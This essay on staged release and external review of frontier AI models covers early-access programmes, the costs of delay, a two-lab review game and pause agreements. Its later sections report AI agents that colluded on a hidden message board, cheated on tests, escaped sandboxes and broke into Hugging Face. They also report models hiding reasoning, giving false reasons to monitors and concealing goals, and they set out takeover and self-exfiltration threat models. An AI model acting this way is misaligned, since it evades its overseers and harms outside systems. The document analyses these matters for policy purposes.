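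The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. He and Schneier could both be right, because an accurate warning can also be good advertising and good business. Glasswing members were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free usage ended. OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). AISI provided some of the evidence that people who suspect a sales pitch need from testers who aren't selling anything.

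### Who gets early access

Staging a release by user group helps the organisations that the lab chooses for early access. The forum post *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* suggests making this a regular part of frontier releases. Labs and the government would agree on a standard group of early users, and each member would report publicly on whether it thought a new model was safe. The reports would be advisory at first, but later a large majority of the group might have to approve a release.

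One commenter replied that in practice "trustworthy" means well connected, so the scheme would give powerful organisations even more power. The commenter added that many targets of cyberattacks would fail the vetting and get no help, while skilled attackers would have a strong incentive to pass it. The author answered that early access would last only two or three months, that labs could monitor how members used a model, and that membership could rotate. The commenter thought a few months was a significant part of a model's useful life, and doubted that labs could find enough trusted organisations to rotate.

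Glasswing partly supports both of them. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the software is safer, including people without access to Mythos. But according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was also the best model yet at a variety of programming tasks, so a partner could gain an advantage unrelated to security over excluded competitors. A lab can reduce this advantage by limiting partners to defensive work, publishing its selection criteria and letting anyone apply. Google prohibits members of its early-access programme from reselling or sharing their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

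Giving early users a vote on general release would add a conflict of interest, because a company with exclusive access could profit by voting to make its competitors wait.

### Astra and Argon

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra by function and user group. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step. Ordinary customers would get the model with its advanced cyber abilities restricted. A small group of "alpha testers" would get those abilities first, and other defenders would get them later through the Daybreak Blue programme.

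Fortune reported that the alpha testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI said it would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" and could help defenders.

Restrictions like these annoy people with legitimate work to do. Frontier models were already refusing requests from many cyber defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately intended, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If a monitor paused a task in ChatGPT, the user might be able to review it and continue, but in the API the task would stop.

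Customers got some protection in return. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Labs have also responded to complaints by giving verified defenders less restricted models, as OpenAI did in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber. That helps a small hospital less if it has no security team to fill in the application. But a lab can also use the complaints to adjust its filters, and Anthropic reported far fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor.

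Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a shorter limited release. On 30 September Google offered it to selected cybersecurity partners through its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* explains that high-priority defenders, such as governments and healthcare providers, get early access so they can improve their defences before new threats arrive. On 13 October Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers worldwide. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports that Google also said it would admit hundreds more partners to Fairwind, whose members get a version without the usual cyber guardrails.

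Those 13 days were a small head start, since patching one serious open-source flaw found by Mythos Preview took slightly longer on average. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google kept testing Argon during that time, but mentions no result that would have postponed the wider release. Google was also under pressure to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. Its early customers included Deloitte and LexisNexis, whose names are useful for selling a model to businesses. Argon's limited release was probably both a security measure and a marketing preview.

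### When a stage is a check

A limited stage can be useful simply because it gives defenders time. To be a check on the release, it has to be able to change what the lab does next, and for that it needs four things:

- a question whose answer matters for the next step, such as whether attackers can get past the filters
- a way to observe the answer during the stage
- a stopping rule, fixed beforehand, that states which result would delay or cancel the next step
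- someone other than the product team to apply the rule, since people who have promised a launch date may be tempted to read an unclear result as a pass

| | Project Glasswing | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Yes: are safeguards strong enough for general release? | Partly: does Astra have "the right calibration"? |
| Way to observe the answer | Partly: Anthropic counted flaws and patches, but tested safeguards separately | Partly: OpenAI monitors its testers, but they are trusted defenders |
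| Stopping rule | No public rule for general release | Partly: the "Critical" rating required stronger safeguards, but there was no public rule for widening access |
| Someone else to apply it | Weak: Anthropic decided, though the White House influenced who got access | Weak: OpenAI decides when to widen access |

Vetted defenders can show Anthropic and OpenAI how useful a model is and how often its filters get in the defenders' way, but they are unlikely to show what a determined criminal would do with it. Both companies needed to know this and had the most trouble observing it. They had to learn it from red teams, testers who play the attacker.

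OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the stopping rule. Its framework defined "Critical" before Astra reached that level, and OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. That rule governed whether the release could start, but OpenAI has publicly promised only to wait until it is confident before giving more people the advanced cyber functions.

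Anthropic could have set a more specific rule for Glasswing. For example, using thresholds invented here, it could have promised in April not to release a Mythos-level model to the public until maintainers had fixed 80% of the serious flaws reported to them at least 90 days earlier, and outside testers had spent 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 would have met the second condition. The first would have delayed the release until at least July, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only 63 days after announcing Glasswing, when no flaw reported since the announcement was 90 days old.

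A strict rule could also make a lab keep waiting when the delay no longer protects anyone. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without adequate safeguards. A lab could state in advance that it may release early if an outside evaluator confirms that a comparable model is already on general release. Without the outside evaluator, the exception would be easy to abuse, because a lab in a hurry can nearly always point to a rival that seems about to catch up.

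## The objection from competition and delay

A lab that delays a release for external review gives its competitors time in which they can overtake it. People who object to review because of this delay make four claims: that the lab loses revenue and market position, that a less careful lab takes the lead, that Chinese companies or open-weight developers catch up, and that users go without something useful. These claims need separate answers. For example, a rule that bound every American lab would keep those labs from overtaking each other during a review, but it might help Chinese companies catch up with all of them.

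### What a delay costs the lab

Labs make this argument to their investors. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent" to staying at the frontier, as Wang and Soni reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Its customers can also leave quickly, since many of the largest have no long contracts, and two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

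Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered that disappointing by the company's standards and attributed it partly to rivals' better models. Growth of 45% in a quarter is about 13% in 30 days. If all of this growth had come from new models, and reviews had delayed each of them by 30 days, revenue would have been about 11% lower, a loss of $1.9 billion. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since some growth comes from new customers for existing models, but the estimate leaves out customers who switch to a competitor.

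A lab's lead is also short. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, the median time at the top of its capability index is about seven weeks. Suppose a lab needs 20 days after training to prepare a launch, and a rival overtakes it 49 days after that launch. The table counts days from the end of training.

| Arrangement | Lab launches | Rival overtakes it | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
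| No review | Day 20 | Day 69 | 49 |
| Lab alone has a 30-day review, after its preparation | Day 50 | Day 69 | 19 |
| Lab alone has a 30-day review, alongside its preparation | Day 30 | Day 69 | 39 |
| Both labs have a 30-day review, after their preparation | Day 50 | Day 99 | 49 |

If a lab is seven weeks ahead of a rival, a month-long review that starts after the lab's own preparation uses up 61% of that lead. Running the review alongside the preparation delays release by only 10 days, or 20% of the lead. If the rival faces the same review, the lab keeps its seven-week lead, but the lead starts a month later.

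These figures assume a typical lead, and half of all leads are shorter. A lab only three weeks ahead would lose its whole lead to a 30-day review. The 10-day figure may also be optimistic, because officials running the White House framework want models that are close to release, which leaves less preparation for the review to overlap with.

However, the top place on an index has limited value. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Many customers will prefer the cheaper model.

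The total delay also depends on whether the lab's researchers can use the model during the review. If they can, work on the next model continues, and every launch comes 30 days later than it otherwise would, but the delay does not grow. If they can't, each generation may add another 30 days, which would put the lab 120 days behind after four generations.

### Less careful rivals

Some people at the labs also object to delay on safety grounds. They argue that if careful labs wait, careless ones will build the most powerful models.

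Anthropic used this argument to explain why it dropped its best-known safety promise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could no longer keep its models safe as they became more capable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", published goals against which Anthropic grades itself. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. The blogger thought Kaplan's logic was sound and found that more worrying than dishonesty would have been.

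Kaplan's argument works if the other labs are less careful and would not slow down in response. Both conditions are hard to check, and every lab can make the same claims about its competitors. If they all believe these claims, they will all hurry because each thinks that doing so is safer.

A leading lab can also influence the others by example. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the tactic but pointed out that a lab in second place could set the same kind of example. He also argued that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to the frontier itself.

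Anthropic's handling of Mythos gives some idea of what a developer loses by delaying a release. Amodei wrote in October that holding the model back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI caught up on cyber benchmarks with GPT-5.5. But investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in late May, while its strongest model was still unavailable to ordinary customers. The company plainly survived the delay, though it might have grown faster without it.

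### China and open weights

American reviewers have no authority over companies in China, and nobody can recall published model weights. A strict review of American models might therefore slow the labs that officials can supervise while others catch up. The senators who criticised the Fable 5 suspension worried about this, and most respondents in the September CBS poll wanted the US to develop AI faster than China.

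Amodei wrote that US labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A 30-day delay would use up between 8% and 16% of that lead. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, and the same delay would use up about a quarter of that gap.

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Alaga and Schuett thought the worry about China was overblown. They expected American pauses to be too short for Chinese companies to catch up meaningfully. They also expected export controls to keep advanced chips scarce in China, and they expected fear of the Communist Party to discourage companies there from building frontier language models.

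The last of these reasons no longer holds up well, because Chinese companies now publish strong models, including Kimi K2.7. The point about short pauses still holds for a single month's delay, but it is weaker if delays accumulate from one model to the next.

A later release might even slow some followers, because a company that copies a model by distillation can't begin until it has access to the model. Review can also help a government prepare for open-weight models. If a reviewer finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, anyone may be able to download a model with the same ability about four months later.

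### What users go without

OpenAI complained about the limited preview of GPT-5.6 because users had to wait for the model. Waiting hurts defenders most. Delaying Mythos Preview by a month would have left the flaws Mozilla found in Firefox open for another month. The White House framework makes this problem worse because even trusted partners get a model only after the government's 30-day period. If an equally capable open-weight model arrives after four months, defenders have about 90 days to prepare instead of 120.

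Safeguards can also withhold benefits after a release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that stricter protections on GPT-6.2 Astra might constrain some vulnerability research and security testing. The losses could extend to medicine. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he joined the field because he thought AI would become the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments.

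But users who wait for a new model can still use existing ones, including those of rival labs, so they lose only the improvement over the best model already available to them. This makes it hard to argue that a delay badly hurts both the lab and its users. If competitors are only weeks behind, the lab may lose many customers, but those customers can buy something nearly as good. Users lose more by waiting for a model that is far ahead of everything else, but in that case the lab has less to fear from its rivals.

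### Errors of delay and errors of release

Drug regulators have faced this choice for decades, because they can do harm by approving a bad drug or by delaying a good one. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the agency's headquarters because patients were dying while they waited for experimental drugs.

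The public notices the harm a drug causes more easily than the harm caused by delaying one. Parents of an injured child know which drug was responsible, but nobody can say which patients would have lived if a drug had come a year earlier. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too slow. An AI lab has a reason to be too fast, since it earns money from a release and outsiders bear much of the harm if something goes wrong.

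How much harm a review must prevent to justify its delay depends mostly on how common risky models are. In the earlier example, where one model in ten is unacceptably risky, the reviewer flags 16% of all models and catches seven in ten of the risky ones. Suppose every model waits 30 days, the flagged ones wait another 60 while the lab fixes them, and the fixes work. The average delay is about 40 days:

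30 + 0.16 × 60 = 39.6

The review prevents harm from 7% of models. It is worthwhile if the harm from one risky model outweighs the benefit of having a new model about 570 days sooner (39.6 / 0.07). If only one model in a hundred is risky, the figure rises to about 5,200 days, or 14 years. The review could easily be worthwhile for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but not for one that might embarrass its developer.

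Nobody knows the right numbers for frontier AI. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, notes that the FDA generally requires studies of a drug's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. AI could cause a much wider and vaguer range of harms, and some of the worst have no past cases to count. He thinks AI risk management could take decades to mature if it develops as it has in other industries.

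Karnofsky disagrees both with people who conclude that AI development should wait until then and with those who conclude that regulation should. He wants companies to treat safety practices the way they treat products, releasing an imperfect version early and improving it often. Google DeepMind did this in 2024 by publishing a safety framework it described as exploratory. Karnofsky suggests that critics should focus less on such a document's lack of rigour than on how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the questions listed as open.

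Karnofsky's approach answers the complaint that review must wait for better science. A 10-day review with a few good tests can start now, and reviewers can learn from its mistakes. But a company that often revises its promises can also weaken them. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in such a revision, and Kaplan attributed the change to competition rather than new evidence about risk. Outsiders following Karnofsky's advice would need to ask why the rules changed as well as how often.

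### A game with two labs

A simple game shows when a lab would choose review even if its rival might not. Labs A and B have each finished a model and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to have it reviewed before release. The points here are invented:

- A review costs a lab 1 point, even if both labs have one.
- A lab that skips review while its rival waits gains 4 points of business.
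- A lab that waits while its rival launches loses 6, because some customers leave for good.
- Skipping review costs a lab *c* points on average, through accidents, lawsuits or government orders.
- It also costs the other lab 3, since anger at one lab spreads to the rest.

The table gives lab A's total. Lab B's position is the same with the names swapped.

| | *c* = 3 | *c* = 6 | *c* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
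| Both review | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A reviews, B skips | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| A skips, B reviews | +1 | −2 | −4 |
| Both skip | −6 | −9 | −11 |

When *c* is 3, A does better by skipping review, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both skip and get −6, although each would get −1 if both reviewed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 6, A does best by copying B. If each lab expects the other to review, both will, and neither has a reason to change. When *c* is 8, A reviews even if B does not.

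In general, a lab will review alone only if *c* is greater than 7, the cost of the review plus the loss from falling behind. If *c* is between 5 and 7, it will review as long as it trusts its rival to do the same. The 3 points of damage from the other lab's behaviour don't affect this choice, because the lab suffers them whatever it chooses, but they give both labs a reason to want a common rule.

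People who warn of a backlash are in effect saying that *c* is large. In the game, review removes *c* completely, but it did not do so for Fable 5. If review only halved *c*, a lab would review alone only when *c* was above 14. Shorter reviews would lower the threshold. If running the review alongside the lab's own preparation cut its loss from 6 points to 3, and review removed all of *c*, the lab would review alone whenever *c* was above 4.

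Real labs release models several times a year, so a lab that waits before one release can choose not to wait before the next if a rival takes advantage. That makes cooperation easier. But there are more than two labs, and they can't always see what the others did, which makes it harder. The White House framework, for example, doesn't require anyone to disclose which companies took part.

### What the labs did

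In September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He added that this did not mean halting training, according to Freedom Bunker. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company said it had called for a slower pace largely because it expected that labs could soon train models that could fully automate AI research. It said Opus 5.5 was not such a model.

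The explanation is consistent with a worry about future models, but it also allowed Anthropic to keep selling new ones. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One would expect these releases if each lab thought the others would keep releasing models.

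OpenAI gave stronger evidence that a lab can hold back a model. On 28 September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought the decision should not be controversial. He told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car knowing that its brakes sometimes failed.

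OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore got an improved Astra two and a half to seven weeks later than planned. In the meantime, Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public and Anthropic released Fable 5.2. OpenAI said its new model beat the strongest Fable on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had also briefly stopped training its most capable systems that autumn.

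One of the world's richest AI companies could thus cancel a release and compete again within two months, but a smaller lab might not be able to. The episode also did little to slow the growth of capabilities, since GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. Because OpenAI made the decision itself, the episode is evidence that a lab can withstand a delay, but not that it would accept one from a reviewer.

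Anthropic then delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety work. Smaller research projects continued.

Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or could confirm when pretraining began. The blogger still believed the company had delayed something, because its prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the news, but they evidently did not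 panic.

### Agreements to wait

Labs would find it easier to wait if they could be sure that the others were waiting too. Alaga and Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop training and deploying it and tell the other labs. They would then pause work on similar models until the developer had analysed the danger and put protections in place. The paper describes four ways to organise this:

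- Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure.
- The labs sign a contract with financial penalties.
- All the labs hire one auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- A law requires testing and pausing, and a regulator enforces it.

Alaga and Schuett preferred a shared auditor in the short term and a law eventually. A shared auditor would solve much of the trust problem in the middle column of the game, where each lab is willing to wait if the other does. It would help less in the first column, where a lab gains by cheating even if its rival waits. Penalties in that case would have to be large enough to outweigh the gain.

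The scheme has other weaknesses. The paper doesn't specify how dangerous a test result must be to trigger a pause, which labs would fight about most. A lab might also trigger a pause dishonestly, either to protect its lead or to catch up. The scheme would cost much more than a review before release, because one failed test could stop several companies' training.

Competition law is a further obstacle. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and the Sherman Act in the United States both restrict agreements between competitors. Companies that jointly agree to hold back products closely resemble a cartel, and Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept public benefit as a defence. They suggest that labs make separate commitments without discussing them, pass warnings through an auditor or regulator, avoid any limits on price or output, and not retaliate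 against labs that don't take part. They do not claim to be antitrust experts, and they recommend getting legal opinions and consulting regulators. The chair of one such regulator, the US Federal Trade Commission, already suspects AI firms of using safety to shut out smaller competitors.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of a text. Researchers usually report its logarithm:

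log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI reported scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

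A shared measure would let labs see whether their rivals were keeping to an agreement. Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its own MAI-2 model, using OpenAI's test data. But scores are hard to compare when labs use different data or split text into different tokens. Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A lab could stay under a limit on perplexity and still build a much more capable model.

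Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. No other lab had agreed to a limit, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questioned whether Anthropic or open-weight developers would agree.

Amodei has concluded that only a law can ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He wants Congress to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exception for safety work. The difference between the two periods is a fair measure of how much longer a lab is willing to wait if its rivals must wait too.

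Critics instead see a motive to limit competition. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that rules written for labs with large legal teams would let incumbents shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had given no thought to who would control the regulator. A law limited to frontier models would spare most small companies, but a delay would hurt a new competitor at the frontier more than Google, because the newcomer would have fewer other products to sell while it waited. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would partly protect such a company by letting it release its model if the government missed its deadline.

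## The objection that release is the wrong point to check

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, like many proposals for external review, would have outsiders examine a model shortly before a lab deploys it. Some safety researchers object that this is too late, because the lab's own staff may already have used the model for weeks or months. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a summer 2026 essay from AI Futures Notes, Anthropic's employees began using the first version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced Mythos Preview. Some safety researchers also think that delaying a release can do harm, because it widens the gap between the models the public can use and those the labs have.

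### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, starts with a comparison to other products. Carmakers crash-test cars and drug companies run trials before they sell anything, which makes sense when the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public before it has any customers, and METR described three ways this could happen:

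- Thieves could steal the weights and use the model to do harm.
- Employees of the lab could misuse it.
- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended, during training or internal use. It might sabotage research, for example, or copy its own weights to outside computers.

A test just before release does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late to stop any harm that staff or the model have already done. METR pointed out that a lab can withdraw a model from customers or tell its staff to stop using it, but once the weights exist, somebody can steal them.

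METR also objected to secrecy. A lab that announces a model only on release has exposed people to risk "without the public's knowledge or consent". People also can't prepare for a model's abilities if they don't know about them. For example, if they knew a lab had a tool for making realistic images of anything, they could be more suspicious of the images they saw.

METR wanted labs to test for dangerous capabilities before staff used a model widely, forecast what the next model could do, protect the weights and disclose how they manage unreleased models. It also wanted them to keep testing before release, which it called "likely a necessary measure" for preventing misuse by outsiders. Its argument therefore supports adding earlier checks but not removing the check before release.

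### The gap between labs and the public

*Beware delaying public deployment* goes further. Its author worries most about an AI seizing power, either for itself or for a few people who control it. The argument has five steps:

1. A lab uses its newest model to do AI research, and so to build the next model.
2. The model that does the research shapes the goals of its successor.
3. Once a successor is capable of taking over, a release check probably won't stop it. The model might fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back, or escape. Competition would also push the lab to release something so useful.
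4. People therefore have to step in earlier, before a lab hands its research over to a model they can't trust.
5. Delaying release meanwhile leaves everyone outside the lab with weaker models. They understand less about what is coming, have worse tools for responding to it, and lose power relative to the lab.

The author tentatively concludes that nobody should delay a release without also slowing down development and internal use.

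Labs do use unreleased models to build new ones, as METR found at Anthropic. There is much less evidence that a model would pass on its goals to the models it helps build. The essay illustrates this claim with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a misaligned model builds an even more powerful one, and company and government leaders come to defer to the new model. There is some evidence that a model could fool its testers. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that more capable models had become better at getting around oversight, including by concealing misaligned objectives, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

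How much a delay harms the public depends partly on what people learn in the meantime. While ordinary customers were waiting for a model like Mythos Preview, AISI published its test results, so anyone could read what the model had done to a simulated network. The essay argues that access for a few selected partners misses most of the benefits of full release, because wide use teaches people what a model can do. Although published tests can't fully replace that experience and leave the lab with the stronger tools, they narrow the gap between what the lab knows and what the public knows.

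The author also admits that release has downsides. Other companies can use a released model to speed up their own research or copy it by distillation, which the author calls plausibly the biggest downside. Delay probably reduces the near-term risk that someone uses a model to cause a catastrophe, and it might be a first step towards delaying internal use. The author is "far from confident" that laws which delay release do more harm than good.

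A lab can put off some legal duties by keeping a model in-house, because several laws attach them to release. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a developer to publish a transparency report before it releases a frontier model, and the EU's AI Act sets conditions for putting one on the European market. The White House framework has a similar fault, because it restricts staff's use of a model once the lab has submitted it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed out that labs might respond by running earlier, less safe versions internally, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*.

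### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with reduced safeguards and on systems meant to keep them off the internet. Around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the tests, some of which were impossible to pass honestly, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They coordinated on what METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls an "unsanctioned message board".

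The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its role on 21 July.

The attack on Hugging Face did not result from a release. OpenAI at first described the most capable model involved as "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later described the model that carried out most of the attack as a research prototype "not intended for release". A reviewer who checked only models intended for release would not have examined it.

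GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and it had gone on general release on 9 July, two days before the break-in. METR had already found a related habit of exploiting bugs in the test environment when it reviewed the model before that release. But METR's report did not govern OpenAI's own tests, in which OpenAI ran the models without the full safeguards that apply to customers.

An earlier review would have had several warning signs to examine. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months beforehand. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI's training had also sometimes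 rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. However, OpenAI's staff already had some of these warnings and the company carried on, so an outside reviewer with the same information would have needed the power to stop the tests, or at least to alert someone who could.

The review that took place was limited. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so their investigation left out the warnings in May and June. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the records, because reading them all by hand would have taken too long. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but were "not confident" they would have noticed, Mother Jones reported.

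OpenAI faced a backlash even though it had not released the main model. The backlash included lawsuits and official inquiries, and Senator Chris Murphy said the incident should "scare the hell out of everyone". The Washington Post's editorial team preferred the term "lab leak" to "escape" because it puts the responsibility on the people who failed to prevent the incident. METR had made a similar comparison in 2025, when it argued that developers of powerful AI should take strong precautions early, as researchers who study dangerous pathogens have to.

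Outside testing can cause such incidents too. Anthropic says in its prospectus that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems because an outside evaluation partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a test, and Transformer reports that the same evaluator, Irregular, had made the same kind of mistake. More review means more tests of dangerous abilities, so a reviewer needs secure systems as much as a lab does.

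### Models that staff would not release

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen people who knew about internal discussions, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). They described models that had become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and that showed less of their reasoning or gave false reasons to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how common these views are or check the behaviour the sources described.

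Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent misuse by customers, but someone could still steal the weights, and the models could still misbehave inside the lab. The gap that *Beware delaying public deployment* warns about would also become permanent. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted part of this argument, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*). The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility began in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

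Politicians responded to these models even though the public could not use them. Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act.

Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced that Anthropic would pause general releases. That pause alone would have been the kind of delay the essay warns about, but Anthropic also slowed development and internal use by postponing pretraining and adopting its 14-day wait. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the wait.

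### What a check at release still does

Release greatly increases the number of people who can misuse a model. Suppose one person in a million would use it to do serious harm. Among 5,000 employees of a lab, the expected number of such people is 0.005, while among 100 million customers it is 100. Employees may have access to versions without safeguards, so each could do more damage, but they would have to be 20,000 times as dangerous on average to pose the same total risk. This calculation covers only misuse by people. A model can also misbehave on its own, as OpenAI's agents did, and that can happen before it has any customers.

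Publishing weights also can't be undone, so review before publication is the last chance to keep a dangerous model from people who might misuse it. People discovered only after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn but still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The same article criticizes the Chinese company DeepSeek for releasing the weights of its v3.2 model without mentioning any safety tests in the system card.

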